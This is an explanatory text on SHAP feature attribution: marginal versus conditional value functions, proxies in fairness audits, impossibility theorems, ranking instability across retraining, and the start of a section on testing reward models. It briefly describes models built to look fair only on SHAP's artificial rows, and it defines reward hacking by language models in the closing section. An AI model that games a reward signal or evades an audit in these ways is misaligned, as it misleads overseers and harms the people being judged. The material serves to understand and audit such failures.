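$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

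Here $x_S$ are the revealed values and $X_{\bar S}$ are the other features, which keep the joint distribution they have in the data. The second rule picks out the applicants who really have had their numbers for two years and averages the predictions for them. This is the **conditional value function**, or observational:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

If people with new numbers tend to be young and badly paid, the second average is lower, because it reflects their low incomes as well as their short phone histories.

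Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule in 2017. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they used marginal ones as an approximation, which is exact if the features are independent.

### Two identical inputs

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that ignores one of its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal to each other. For a row in which both are 1, the value functions are:

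| Features revealed | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third line. If $x_2$ is 1, then $x_1$ must be 1 too, so the conditional expectation is 1. Under the marginal rule, $x_1$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model does not use $x_2$.

Two features have two possible orders. Under the conditional rule, revealing $x_2$ first moves the expected prediction from 1/2 to 1, and revealing it second doesn't move it. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is therefore

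$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4},$$

and $x_1$ also gets 1/4. Under the marginal rule, $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1/2. In a row of zeros the signs are reversed, so a ranking by average absolute value would show a tie under the conditional rule.

Despite appearances, this is consistent with the Shapley axiom that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that the axiom applies to the value function $v$, not the model $f$. Under the conditional rule, $x_2$ does contribute to $v$.

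The features don't have to be identical for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional scores for a linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1).$$

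The marginal scores are just the first terms, $\beta_1 x_1$ and $\beta_2 x_2$. Models A ($2x_1$) and B ($x_1 + x_2$), whose inputs have a correlation of 0.95, are both of this form. If the features are normally distributed, their average absolute scores are:

| | A: $X_1$ | A: $X_2$ | B: $X_1$ | B: $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

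The conditional scores of the two models are almost the same, although model A never uses $X_2$.

### Why the marginal rule matches an intervention

The marginal value function is also the expected output under an intervention, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, because overwriting some inputs leaves the others as they are in the data. Each step in a marginal Shapley calculation therefore compares the model's average output under two interventions on its inputs.

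Janzing and colleagues explain the problem with the conditional rule by imagining a hidden common cause of three inputs. When $x_1$ is high, $x_2$ and $x_3$ tend to be high too, so the average output among rows with a high $x_1$ partly reflects the influence of the other two. Setting $x_1$ by hand breaks its link with $x_2$ and $x_3$ but not their link with each other. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation in the SHAP software was already the right quantity, and that researchers working on better estimates of the conditional averages were making SHAP worse.

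Many later papers adopted this interpretation. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, for example, uses the do notation for the marginal value function. But according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional version has become standard. An unlabelled Shapley value could therefore be either marginal or conditional.

### The case for crediting an unused input

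In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22. They first ask whether a feature should get credit if changing it alone never changes the output.

One reason to give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use directly is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, which in the United States often served to exclude Black applicants. A model that receives an applicant's postcode but not their race can have the same effect. Race doesn't affect the model's output when the postcode is fixed, so its marginal Shapley value would be zero. Its conditional Shapley value would be nonzero, because knowing an applicant's race helps to predict their postcode and therefore the model's output. An auditor can compute this conditional value even though race isn't an input to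 the model, provided that the data include it.

In the two-feature example, let $x_1$ be the postcode and $x_2$ the applicant's group. The conditional score of 1/4 correctly indicates that the model's output differs between groups, but it doesn't show whether the model uses group membership directly. It also understates the difference, because the model predicts 1 for every member of one group, 1/2 above the average. An auditor who only wants to know whether predictions differ by group can compare the groups' average predictions.

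Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a model to which someone adds an exact copy of an existing feature. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coin flips, and the model predicts 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, each has a conditional Shapley value of 3/8. If the analyst adds $C$, a copy of $B$, the score of $A$ rises to 5/12, and $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. The model's prediction for every real row stays the same, but $A$ now scores two and a half times as much as $B$, and the combined score of $B$ and $C$, 1/3, is less than $B$ had alone. If $B$ is a protected attribute and $C$ is a seemingly neutral column that matches it, a fairness audit that includes $C$ could report a different number for $B$ than one that leaves it out.

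Conditional Shapley values are also hard to estimate. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets to condition on, more than a million for 20 features, and few rows in a real dataset match an applicant on several features at once. The analyst therefore needs a separate model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model affect the scores.

### Applicants who cannot exist

The marginal rule avoids these problems but, like shuffling, makes the model extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. If we fix the first two columns and draw the third from other rows, the third value will almost never be the product of the first two, so the explanation depends on predictions for rows that could never occur.

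Someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminate when scoring real applicants but behave differently on the artificial rows that SHAP generates. The resulting explanations make the models look fair.

A marginal score can be zero for every real row even when the model uses the feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed such a case with two features whose values lie on a ring. The same happens to $x_1$ in a smaller invented example. Let $x_2$ be 1 if an applicant has a credit card, as half of them do, and 0 otherwise. Let $x_1$ be last month's change in the card balance in hundreds of pounds, which is −1, 0 or 1, with rises and falls equally common. People without a card always have $x_1 = 0$. The model's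 output is $x_1$ for cardholders and $-3x_1$ for people without a card, so it is 0 for every real applicant without one.

Suppose a cardholder's balance rose by 1. If the balance is revealed first, the marginal rule averages over people with and without cards, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3) = -1$, a fall of 1 from the overall average of 0. If the balance is revealed after the card, the expected output rises from 0 to 1. The two contributions cancel, so the balance scores 0 and the card scores 1, the whole output. The same happens with the sign reversed when the balance falls, so the balance scores 0 in both cases even though it is the only thing that changes the output among cardholders.

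Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose their function deliberately, and exact cancellation would be unlikely in a model trained in the ordinary way. But training does nothing to make the model's predictions sensible when the card balance is changed for someone without a card, and partial cancellation would be hard to notice.

### Is the conditional version a mistake?

Rozenfeld argues that the conditional version is unsound, while the marginal one has only practical problems. He starts from Shapley variants that use a known causal graph. These methods reveal the cause first and credit it with the change it brings about in the other feature. Rozenfeld shows that for two features, the ordinary conditional Shapley value is the average of the result when $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and the result when $x_2$ causes $x_1$. An analyst would get the same value by assuming, only because the features are correlated,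 that each causes the other half the time. The extrapolation in the marginal version comes from sparse data or a badly behaved model, and he expects that analysts can often reduce it.

This is a good argument against reading a conditional score as the effect of an input. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ gets its 1/4 only because revealing $x_2$ changes the expected value of $x_1$, and editing the $x_2$ field would not change $x_1$. But the argument doesn't apply to someone who only wants to know what they can infer about the output from a feature. A person who learns that $x_2$ is 1 should expect an output of 1, regardless of what causes that output.

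Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops confidence intervals for a conditional score but accepts that the marginal version has a sound causal interpretation, and says that the two estimate different quantities. The marginal version, with a check for extrapolation, is the right one for claims that an input changes the model's output. The conditional version suits claims that a feature carries information about the output, including information that the model gets through a proxy.

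### A score of zero and an effect of one

Even a marginal Shapley value doesn't measure how much the output changes when an input changes. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with independent, mean-zero inputs, and take the point (1, 0). The output there and the average output are both 0. Revealing only $x_1$ gives an expected output of $1 \times 0 = 0$, and revealing only $x_2$ gives $0 \times 0 = 0$. All four values of $v$ are zero, so both inputs have a Shapley value of zero. But raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ stays at 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

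Correlation does not explain the difference between the Shapley value of $x_2$ and the effect of raising $x_2$ to 1, since the two value functions are equal when the inputs are independent. The Shapley value compares the output at the current value of $x_2$ with the average output over the values $x_2$ has in other rows, and at this point the two happen to be equal. The effect of raising $x_2$ to 1 compares the current output with the output at that one value.

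Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies any number of independent inputs with mean zero, the inputs in any given row all get the same Shapley value. For example, if there are two inputs, 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 1/2, even though raising the first by one would add 0.1 to the output and raising the second by one would add 10.

The sign of a Shapley value can also mislead. In another of their examples, the model is $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$ and its single input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. She might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise her output further, but 2 is the highest output the model can give, so any change to $x$ would lower it.

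### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Some researchers read Shapley values near zero as the absence of an effect. For example, one study of cancer trials concluded from such values that certain eligibility criteria made no difference to the estimated survival benefit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) quotes this inference and proves that methods like SHAP can't support it in general.

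Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is **complete** if the scores for a row add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. It is **linear** if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP isn't linear in this sense when features are correlated. In the model $f = x_1$, the function of $x_2$ is zero, but conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of 1/4. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version to future work, though they expect a similar result to hold.

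Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes as one input moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. She has two possibilities in mind, say that the output rises or that it falls, and she decides between them by some rule based on the attribution scores. Let specificity be the probability that she is right when the output rises, and sensitivity the probability that she is right when it falls, each for the model in the class on which her rule does worst. The theorem states that for every rule,

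$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gets 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "falls" gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No rule based on the scores can do better than such guesses.

The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the background data lie farther than $\delta$ from it. The class of models must also include ones that combine any of the behaviours in question near the current value with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last requirement, but linear models don't.

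The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant. Suppose there is one input, spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the background data, and the applicant's value is 0. The models $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = -x$ both predict 0 for her and have an average prediction of 0, so both scores are 0. Lowering each function at some distance from 0 until its average is −1 makes both scores 1. The models are unchanged near the applicant, where one still rises and the other still falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is possible for any local behaviour and any score.

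This is a worst-case result, so the models people actually train may still be simple enough for the scores to be useful. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input slightly would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in nearly every test. Simple gradients, which measure the slope of the model at a point, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

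The first test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because it predicts an increase whenever the score is above some threshold. That rule fails even for the loan formula, where the applicant's score for phone years is −6 but the weight is +2. A user who knows that the model is linear and that the average is five years can recover the weight by dividing −6 by −3, the applicant's difference from the average. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every rule, including those that use the average.

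The theorem is about what a user can't learn from attribution methods that have two particular properties. Other papers sometimes overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP satisfies both properties.

What Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to define the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. They calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether an output that starts at zero ever reaches $\varepsilon$ as one input rises by up to $\delta$. If the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of the input, then testing $n$ random values detects such a change with a probability of at least

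$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and never raises a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 92% for five runs. Checking all combinations of ten inputs to the same standard takes about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Most questions about a loan application concern one or two fields, so this is rarely an obstacle for a bank.

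### Simple models and wider checks

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study when the scores do give information about the model. They start with the set of models that a user considers possible after seeing a prediction, and call an explanation informative if it makes this set less complex, as measured by how well the models in it could fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP values are informative for a decision tree that is known to be shallow, but not if the model could be any decision tree. The developer can also make an explanation informative by stating a region around the applicant in which the explanation stays nearly the same.

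*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result: scores for single features fail even for very simple functions when some features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) discusses the plots that analysts often draw of a feature's SHAP values against the feature itself. In an additive model, which is a sum of functions of one feature each, the plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with that feature. The loan formula is additive, so raising phone years from two to eight increases both their Shapley value (from −6 to +6) and the prediction by 12 points. This holds for marginal scores even if the inputs are correlated.

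In models with interactions, a plot of a feature's SHAP value against the feature's value can show the wrong direction for its effect on the prediction. In one example, a model predicts heart disease. Among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP value of age rises with age, but raising the patient's own age while keeping everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk. This happens because the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and the plot for age leaves those changes out.

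The proposed remedy is to add the missing information to the plot. For every patient in the neighbourhood, the developer varies the age, records the change in the prediction, and draws lines at the largest and smallest changes. The plot is a fair guide to what happens when age changes only if the lines are close together.

### What to check in a SHAP report

The first thing to check is which value function was used, because neither the label "SHAP" nor the algorithm's name identifies it. TreeSHAP, the fast version for decision trees, has a marginal mode and a "path-dependent" mode, which fills in missing features according to how many training rows went down each branch. Gnasso notes that recent releases use the marginal mode by default. The path-dependent mode is usually described as conditional, but as Kumar and colleagues point out, it always gives a score of 0 to a feature that the trees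 never split on. If a tree splits only on $x_1$, the identical $x_2$ would get 0, not 1/4. An auditor looking for proxies therefore needs a method that models how features depend on one another.

Shapley values also depend on the background data, the rows from which the software takes values for the unrevealed features. These rows determine the average that each prediction is compared with. If the bank uses all applicants, who have had their phone numbers for five years on average, the applicant with a two-year-old number gets −6 for phone years. If it uses only approved applicants, who average seven years, she gets −10 from the same model. Both are correct, but the first helps explain why her score differs from the average for all applicants, and the second why it differs from the average for approved applicants. Anyone reporting Shapley values should state which rows they used and how many,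 since a small random sample adds noise.

The ranking also depends on which rows are explained. If all the applicants in those rows have had their phone numbers for about five years, averaging absolute scores would put phone years near the bottom, even though the model gives that feature a weight of 2. Scores on training rows can also favour features the model used to memorise those rows.

A near-zero average score on real rows doesn't justify dropping a field, as the credit-card example shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average does justify it if the analyst first shuffles every column separately and computes the SHAP values on the shuffled rows. In the credit-card example, shuffling produces people without a card whose balance rose by 1. Their score for the balance is −2, so the average is no longer zero and the bank would keep the field. The shuffled scores are less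 useful for ranking the remaining fields, because some of them come from combinations of values that no real applicant will have.

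## Checking whether the ranking survives retraining

A bank that retrains its loan model on the same loans, with the same code, may find a different feature at the top of the ranking. Training often involves random choices, such as which rows and columns each tree can use, and a new random seed (the number that determines those choices) gives a slightly different model that is usually about as accurate. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a large study of explanation methods for tabular data, found that explanations often changed after small random changes to the data or the algorithm, and were less stable than the predictions. It found no link between a model's accuracy and the stability of its explanations.

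### How equally good models come to disagree

When two inputs are correlated, models such as $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ can predict almost equally well, and chance may decide which one the bank gets. This happens easily in gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence and fits each tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated and equally useful for predicting repayment. If the first tree happens to split on income, it removes much of the error that the debt ratio could also have removed, so later trees gain less from splitting on the debt ratio. With another seed, the first tree may split on the debt ratio instead, and the two features swap places in the ranking.

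Adding trees to the model doesn't make its scores more reproducible. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, one large boosted model with as many trees as a collection of smaller models combined gave the least reproducible scores of any method tested.

Many different models can be equally good. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

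### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that the disagreement limits what any ranking can do. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. They define three properties:

- A ranking is **faithful** to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is **stable** if it is the same ranking for every model that training might produce.
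- It is **complete** if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Suppose income scores higher than the debt ratio in one fit, $f$, and lower in another, $f'$. A complete ranking has to put one above the other. If it puts income above the debt ratio for $f$ and is stable, it does the same for $f'$. But the debt ratio scores higher in $f'$, so the ranking isn't faithful to $f'$. Putting the debt ratio above income would instead make the ranking unfaithful to $f$. So no ranking can be complete, stable, and faithful to both fits.

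The proof, which Caraker and colleagues also checked by computer, assumes only that for every pair of features in a correlated group, some two models order the pair in opposite ways. The result follows easily from that assumption, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, because no single fixed order can match two models that disagree. The practical question is when models disagree. If two features are interchangeable in the population and the training procedure favours neither, swapping their roles in any model gives another model with the same expected error and the two scores exchanged. Each order should then come up in about half of all fits.

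Correlation between features is not enough on its own to make their ranking unstable, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it is. In simulations with two features correlated at 0.9, their order flipped about half the time when both had a weight of 1, and never when the weights were 1.5 and 0.5. It is less clear what happens between these two cases, because for weights that differ by 0.2, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

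### How lopsided the scores become

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much a boosted model exaggerates the importance of whichever feature it happens to use first. If two features have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the part of the second that the first doesn't determine has a variance of $1 - \rho^2$. In an idealised account of boosting, the trees split on the second feature $1 - \rho^2$ times for every split on the first. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, then

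$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{second}}} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, this is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so one of two equally useful features would seem to matter about five times as much as the other.

Split counts in real boosted trees were much less lopsided than the formula predicts. At the same correlation, the measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 2.5 for trees ten levels deep. One reason is that the formula assumes the first feature's splits capture all of its variance. A single split only separates high values from low ones, which captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Multiplying $\rho^2$ by 0.64 in the formula lowers the predicted ratio to 2.1, close to the measured value for single-split trees.

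A random forest trains its trees independently, so no tree corrects another's errors. Equally useful correlated features get about the same number of splits, and the ratio of their split counts approaches 1 as the forest grows. Their order can still flip from one forest to the next, but the near-tie will be visible in their scores.

Caraker and colleagues go too far in putting the ratio for the lasso at infinity for any positive correlation. They reason that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. It often does this with near-copies in a limited sample, as it did in the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues. But if the outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise and there are plenty of data, the lasso must give both features the same weight at any correlation below 1. If the best weights were unequal, swapping them would give an equally good solution, and the average of the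 two would be better than either. Caraker and colleagues did not run experiments on the lasso or on forests for this comparison.

### How often rankings flip

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They trained 20 boosted models on each dataset with different seeds and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value on a fixed sample of rows. They checked every pair of features whose correlation was above 0.5 in absolute value. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had a correlated pair and 52 (68%) were unstable.

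One failing pair near the bottom of a ranking is enough to make a dataset unstable, so the 68% figure doesn't mean that those rankings are unreliable from top to bottom. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could fail, which probably explains much of why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a pair with a true flip rate of exactly 10% would cross the threshold in only 32% of such tests. But the test can also err in the other direction. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. At that rate, a dataset with 20 independent pairs of this kind would count as unstable about 79% of the time.

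Their study of one dataset, with 569 breast tumour samples and 30 features, gives a better idea of which pairs of features swap ranks. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, swapped at a rate of 48% across 50 models. Two other features, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, swapped at a rate of only 2%. Some of the swaps happened because the test rows changed along with the seed. With the rows fixed, 102 of the 435 pairs were unstable, down from 162.

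The paper opens with an illustration in which income and the debt ratio have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. It suggests that each could rank first in about half of 20 retrainings, so a lender would give refused applicants a different reason depending on the seed. The measured results show fewer flips. In simulated data where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, their order flipped 8% of the time across 25 models. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American lender, none of the three correlated pairs flipped, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

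Explanations of single decisions were less stable. A simulation of loan decisions included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Refitting, testing and averaging

Caraker and colleagues recommend refitting the model with at least five seeds and testing each pair of correlated features. If the difference between the two scores has mean $\bar{D}$ and standard deviation $s$ over $M$ fits, the test statistic is

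$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}.$$

If $Z$ is below 1.96, the order isn't settled, so the analyst averages each feature's importance over about 25 fits and reports a tie between features whose order is still unclear.

Suppose income's score minus the debt ratio's is 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in five fits. The mean is 0.06, the standard deviation is 0.21 and $Z$ is 0.65, so the bank can't tell which feature ranks higher. A formula in the paper, $2.71\,s^2/\bar{D}^2$, gives the number of fits needed for the average scores to rank the two features correctly 95% of the time. Here that number is about 33, though five fits give only a rough estimate of $\bar{D}$.

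A pair that passes the test may still flip often. Caraker and colleagues put the flip rate of such pairs at roughly 2.5% or less, but this doesn't follow from their formulas. With five fits and a $Z$ of 1.96, the mean difference is only 0.88 standard deviations, and about 19% of single fits would show the opposite order. With 25 fits and the same $Z$, about 35% would. Passing the test settles only the average order, so the analyst should also report how many fits showed each order. The threshold of 1.96 is also too low for five fits. Two features that are truly tied would pass about 12% of the time, and a threshold of 2.78 would reduce this to the intended 5%.

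Averaging makes rankings more reproducible. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, it cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% for single models to 3.7% for averages of 25 models. Recomputing SHAP values on resampled rows for the same model made no difference, because the rankings differed between models. On a dataset of 1,000 German loans, the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone changed places in 40% of single fits but not in averages of 25.

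Some pairs of features need many more fits. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the flip rate was still 29.8% with 25 models, and by the formula about 120 are needed. The paper reports no flips with 50 models, but this is probably weak evidence that the ranking is stable, because the experiment had only 50 models and so only one possible average of 50.

How much averaging can improve stability also varies by dataset. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, averaging raised a measure of ranking stability from 0.339 to 0.925 on the tumour data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices.

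A proxy such as phone years could rank first in every refit, so agreement among refits is no evidence of a real-world effect.

### The range over all good models

Changing the seed explores only the models that one training procedure tends to produce. Fisher and colleagues had already proposed considering every good model in a class, however an analyst might arrive at it. They start from a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and collect all models in the class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher:

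$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \}.$$

**Model class reliance** is the range from the lowest to the highest permutation importance that a feature has in any of these models. If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class relies on it.

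The table gives these ranges for linear models with two inputs of variance 1 and correlation 0.95. The noise also has variance 1, the reference is the best linear model, and the tolerance is 0.1. An input's importance is the rise in squared error after shuffling its values.

| How the outcome arises | Range for $X_1$ | Range for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon$ | 2.1 to 17.7 | about 0 to 1.9 |
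| $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$ | about 0 to 7.8 | about 0 to 7.8 |

In the first case, every good model relies on $X_1$. In the second, a good model can omit either feature, and an analyst who happened to fit $1.95x_1$ would wrongly conclude that only $X_1$ carries signal.

Separate importance ranges for the two features don't show that every good model needs at least one of them. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps this information by treating each good model as a point whose coordinates are its importance scores for each feature. In the second case, the cloud of points includes some near (7.8, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 7.8), but none near (0, 0). *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) returns to rankings, but ranks one feature above another only when all the good models agree on that order.

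The ranges depend on the tolerance and the class of models, and they can be hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues give methods for linear and kernel models but describe neural networks as an open problem. For small decision trees, researchers can now list all the good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-best ones, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. τ was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for one called "bank". Using the 100 best trees instead of one raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.64, so a modest number of good models may be enough to approximate the ranking from the larger set.

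*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does something similar for logistic regressions limited to ten features each. It collects 1,000 near-optimal models of simulated data with 1,000 correlated features, and plots each feature's lowest and highest importance across these models beside its importance in the best model. Some of the models use plausible features that the best model leaves out.

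A set of good models still comes from one sample of data, and a new sample may give a different set. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures for such sets were unstable and proposed a distribution of importance instead. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extended the approach to cases where a relevant variable was never measured.

### The model in use

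If refits disagree, the ranking may still accurately describe the model that the bank uses, even though it is not a fact about the data. Suppose that two inputs are near-copies, that half of all fits give $2x_1$ and the other half $2x_2$, and that the bank has deployed $2x_1$. The average absolute SHAP values in the deployed model are 1.6 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. Averaged over many fits, both are 0.8, so the recommended report would be a tie. The tie correctly describes what the training procedure tends to produce. But changing $X_2$ would not alter any of the deployed model's predictions, so the unstable ranking with $X_1$ first was right about that model.

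Caraker and colleagues recognise that explaining one model and explaining a training procedure are different goals, and that a fixed model has a fixed ranking. Some of their advice blurs the difference. They suggest that a lender could use the average of 25 models to tell refused applicants that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main risk factors. That would be false if the model that refused them used only income. They also compare a SHAP audit for proxies of race to a coin flip, because retraining may reverse the result. But retraining changes the model, so two auditors who reach opposite conclusions about two trained models may both be right. The lender should repeat the audit each time it retrains.

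The bank could avoid the conflict by deploying the average of the 25 models' predictions. The marginal Shapley values of an averaged model are the averages of the separate models' values, so they would describe the model in use and would also vary less from one retraining to the next. (The analyst has to average the signed values for each applicant before taking absolute values.)

A bank that keeps a single model can use the test in *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026), which needs no refitting. The test replaces one feature in each held-out row with a typical value, such as the training mean, and records how much the loss rises. The feature counts as significant if the loss rises in clearly more than half of the rows. The p-value accounts for chance in the choice of test rows but not in the choice of seed, which is appropriate for a claim about one fitted model.

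Giesecke and colleagues also show that rankings can be stable when inputs are correlated. They trained neural networks on ten simulated datasets, each with a million training rows. Two features with a correlation of 0.85 but different weights, 4 and 6, kept the same ranks in all ten runs. The only two features that swapped places have identical roles, because they affect the outcome solely through their product.

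Both papers study the same credit card data from Taiwan, which include six monthly bill amounts. Caraker and colleagues found that two of these, with a correlation of 0.95, still swapped places in the ranking 16% of the time after averaging over 25 models. Giesecke and colleagues tested an average of 100 boosted models and found no significant contribution from any single bill amount. The ranking among the bills may therefore matter little, although the bills could still be important as a group.

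Outsiders cannot compute importance scores for a secret model, but the range of scores across good models may still provide some information about it. Fisher and colleagues used this approach to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They fitted a flexible class of models to its published risk scores and calculated how heavily a model could rely on race and sex while still reproducing those scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the risk scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

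## Testing a ranking by changing the inputs of a reward model

An analyst can test the bank's loan formula by typing a different number into one field, but a model that reads text has no such fields. Making a letter more polite requires changing its words, which may also make it longer or vaguer. Researchers have recently found ways around this problem for reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score a language model's responses.

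Developers train a reward model to score responses, using pairs in which people have marked the response they prefer. They then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Any quirk in the scoring can spread to the language model. If lists earn extra points, for example, the language model may give users lists even when a list doesn't help. Researchers call this reward hacking.

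Developers want to know which attributes of a response raise the score a reward model gives it. They can measure the length, tone and formatting of thousands of responses and rank these attributes by how well they predict the score. But an attribute may predict a high score only because it tends to occur with something else that raises the score.

### Comparing responses with and without an attribute

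Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, begin with the simplest comparison. They label a response $w = 1$ if it has the attribute and $w = 0$ if it doesn't, and subtract one group's average reward from the other's:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i).$$

Here $R(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups. But the groups may differ in other ways. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also have more typos, the difference in reward between positive and negative reviews includes the effect of the typos, and collecting more reviews doesn't remove that effect.

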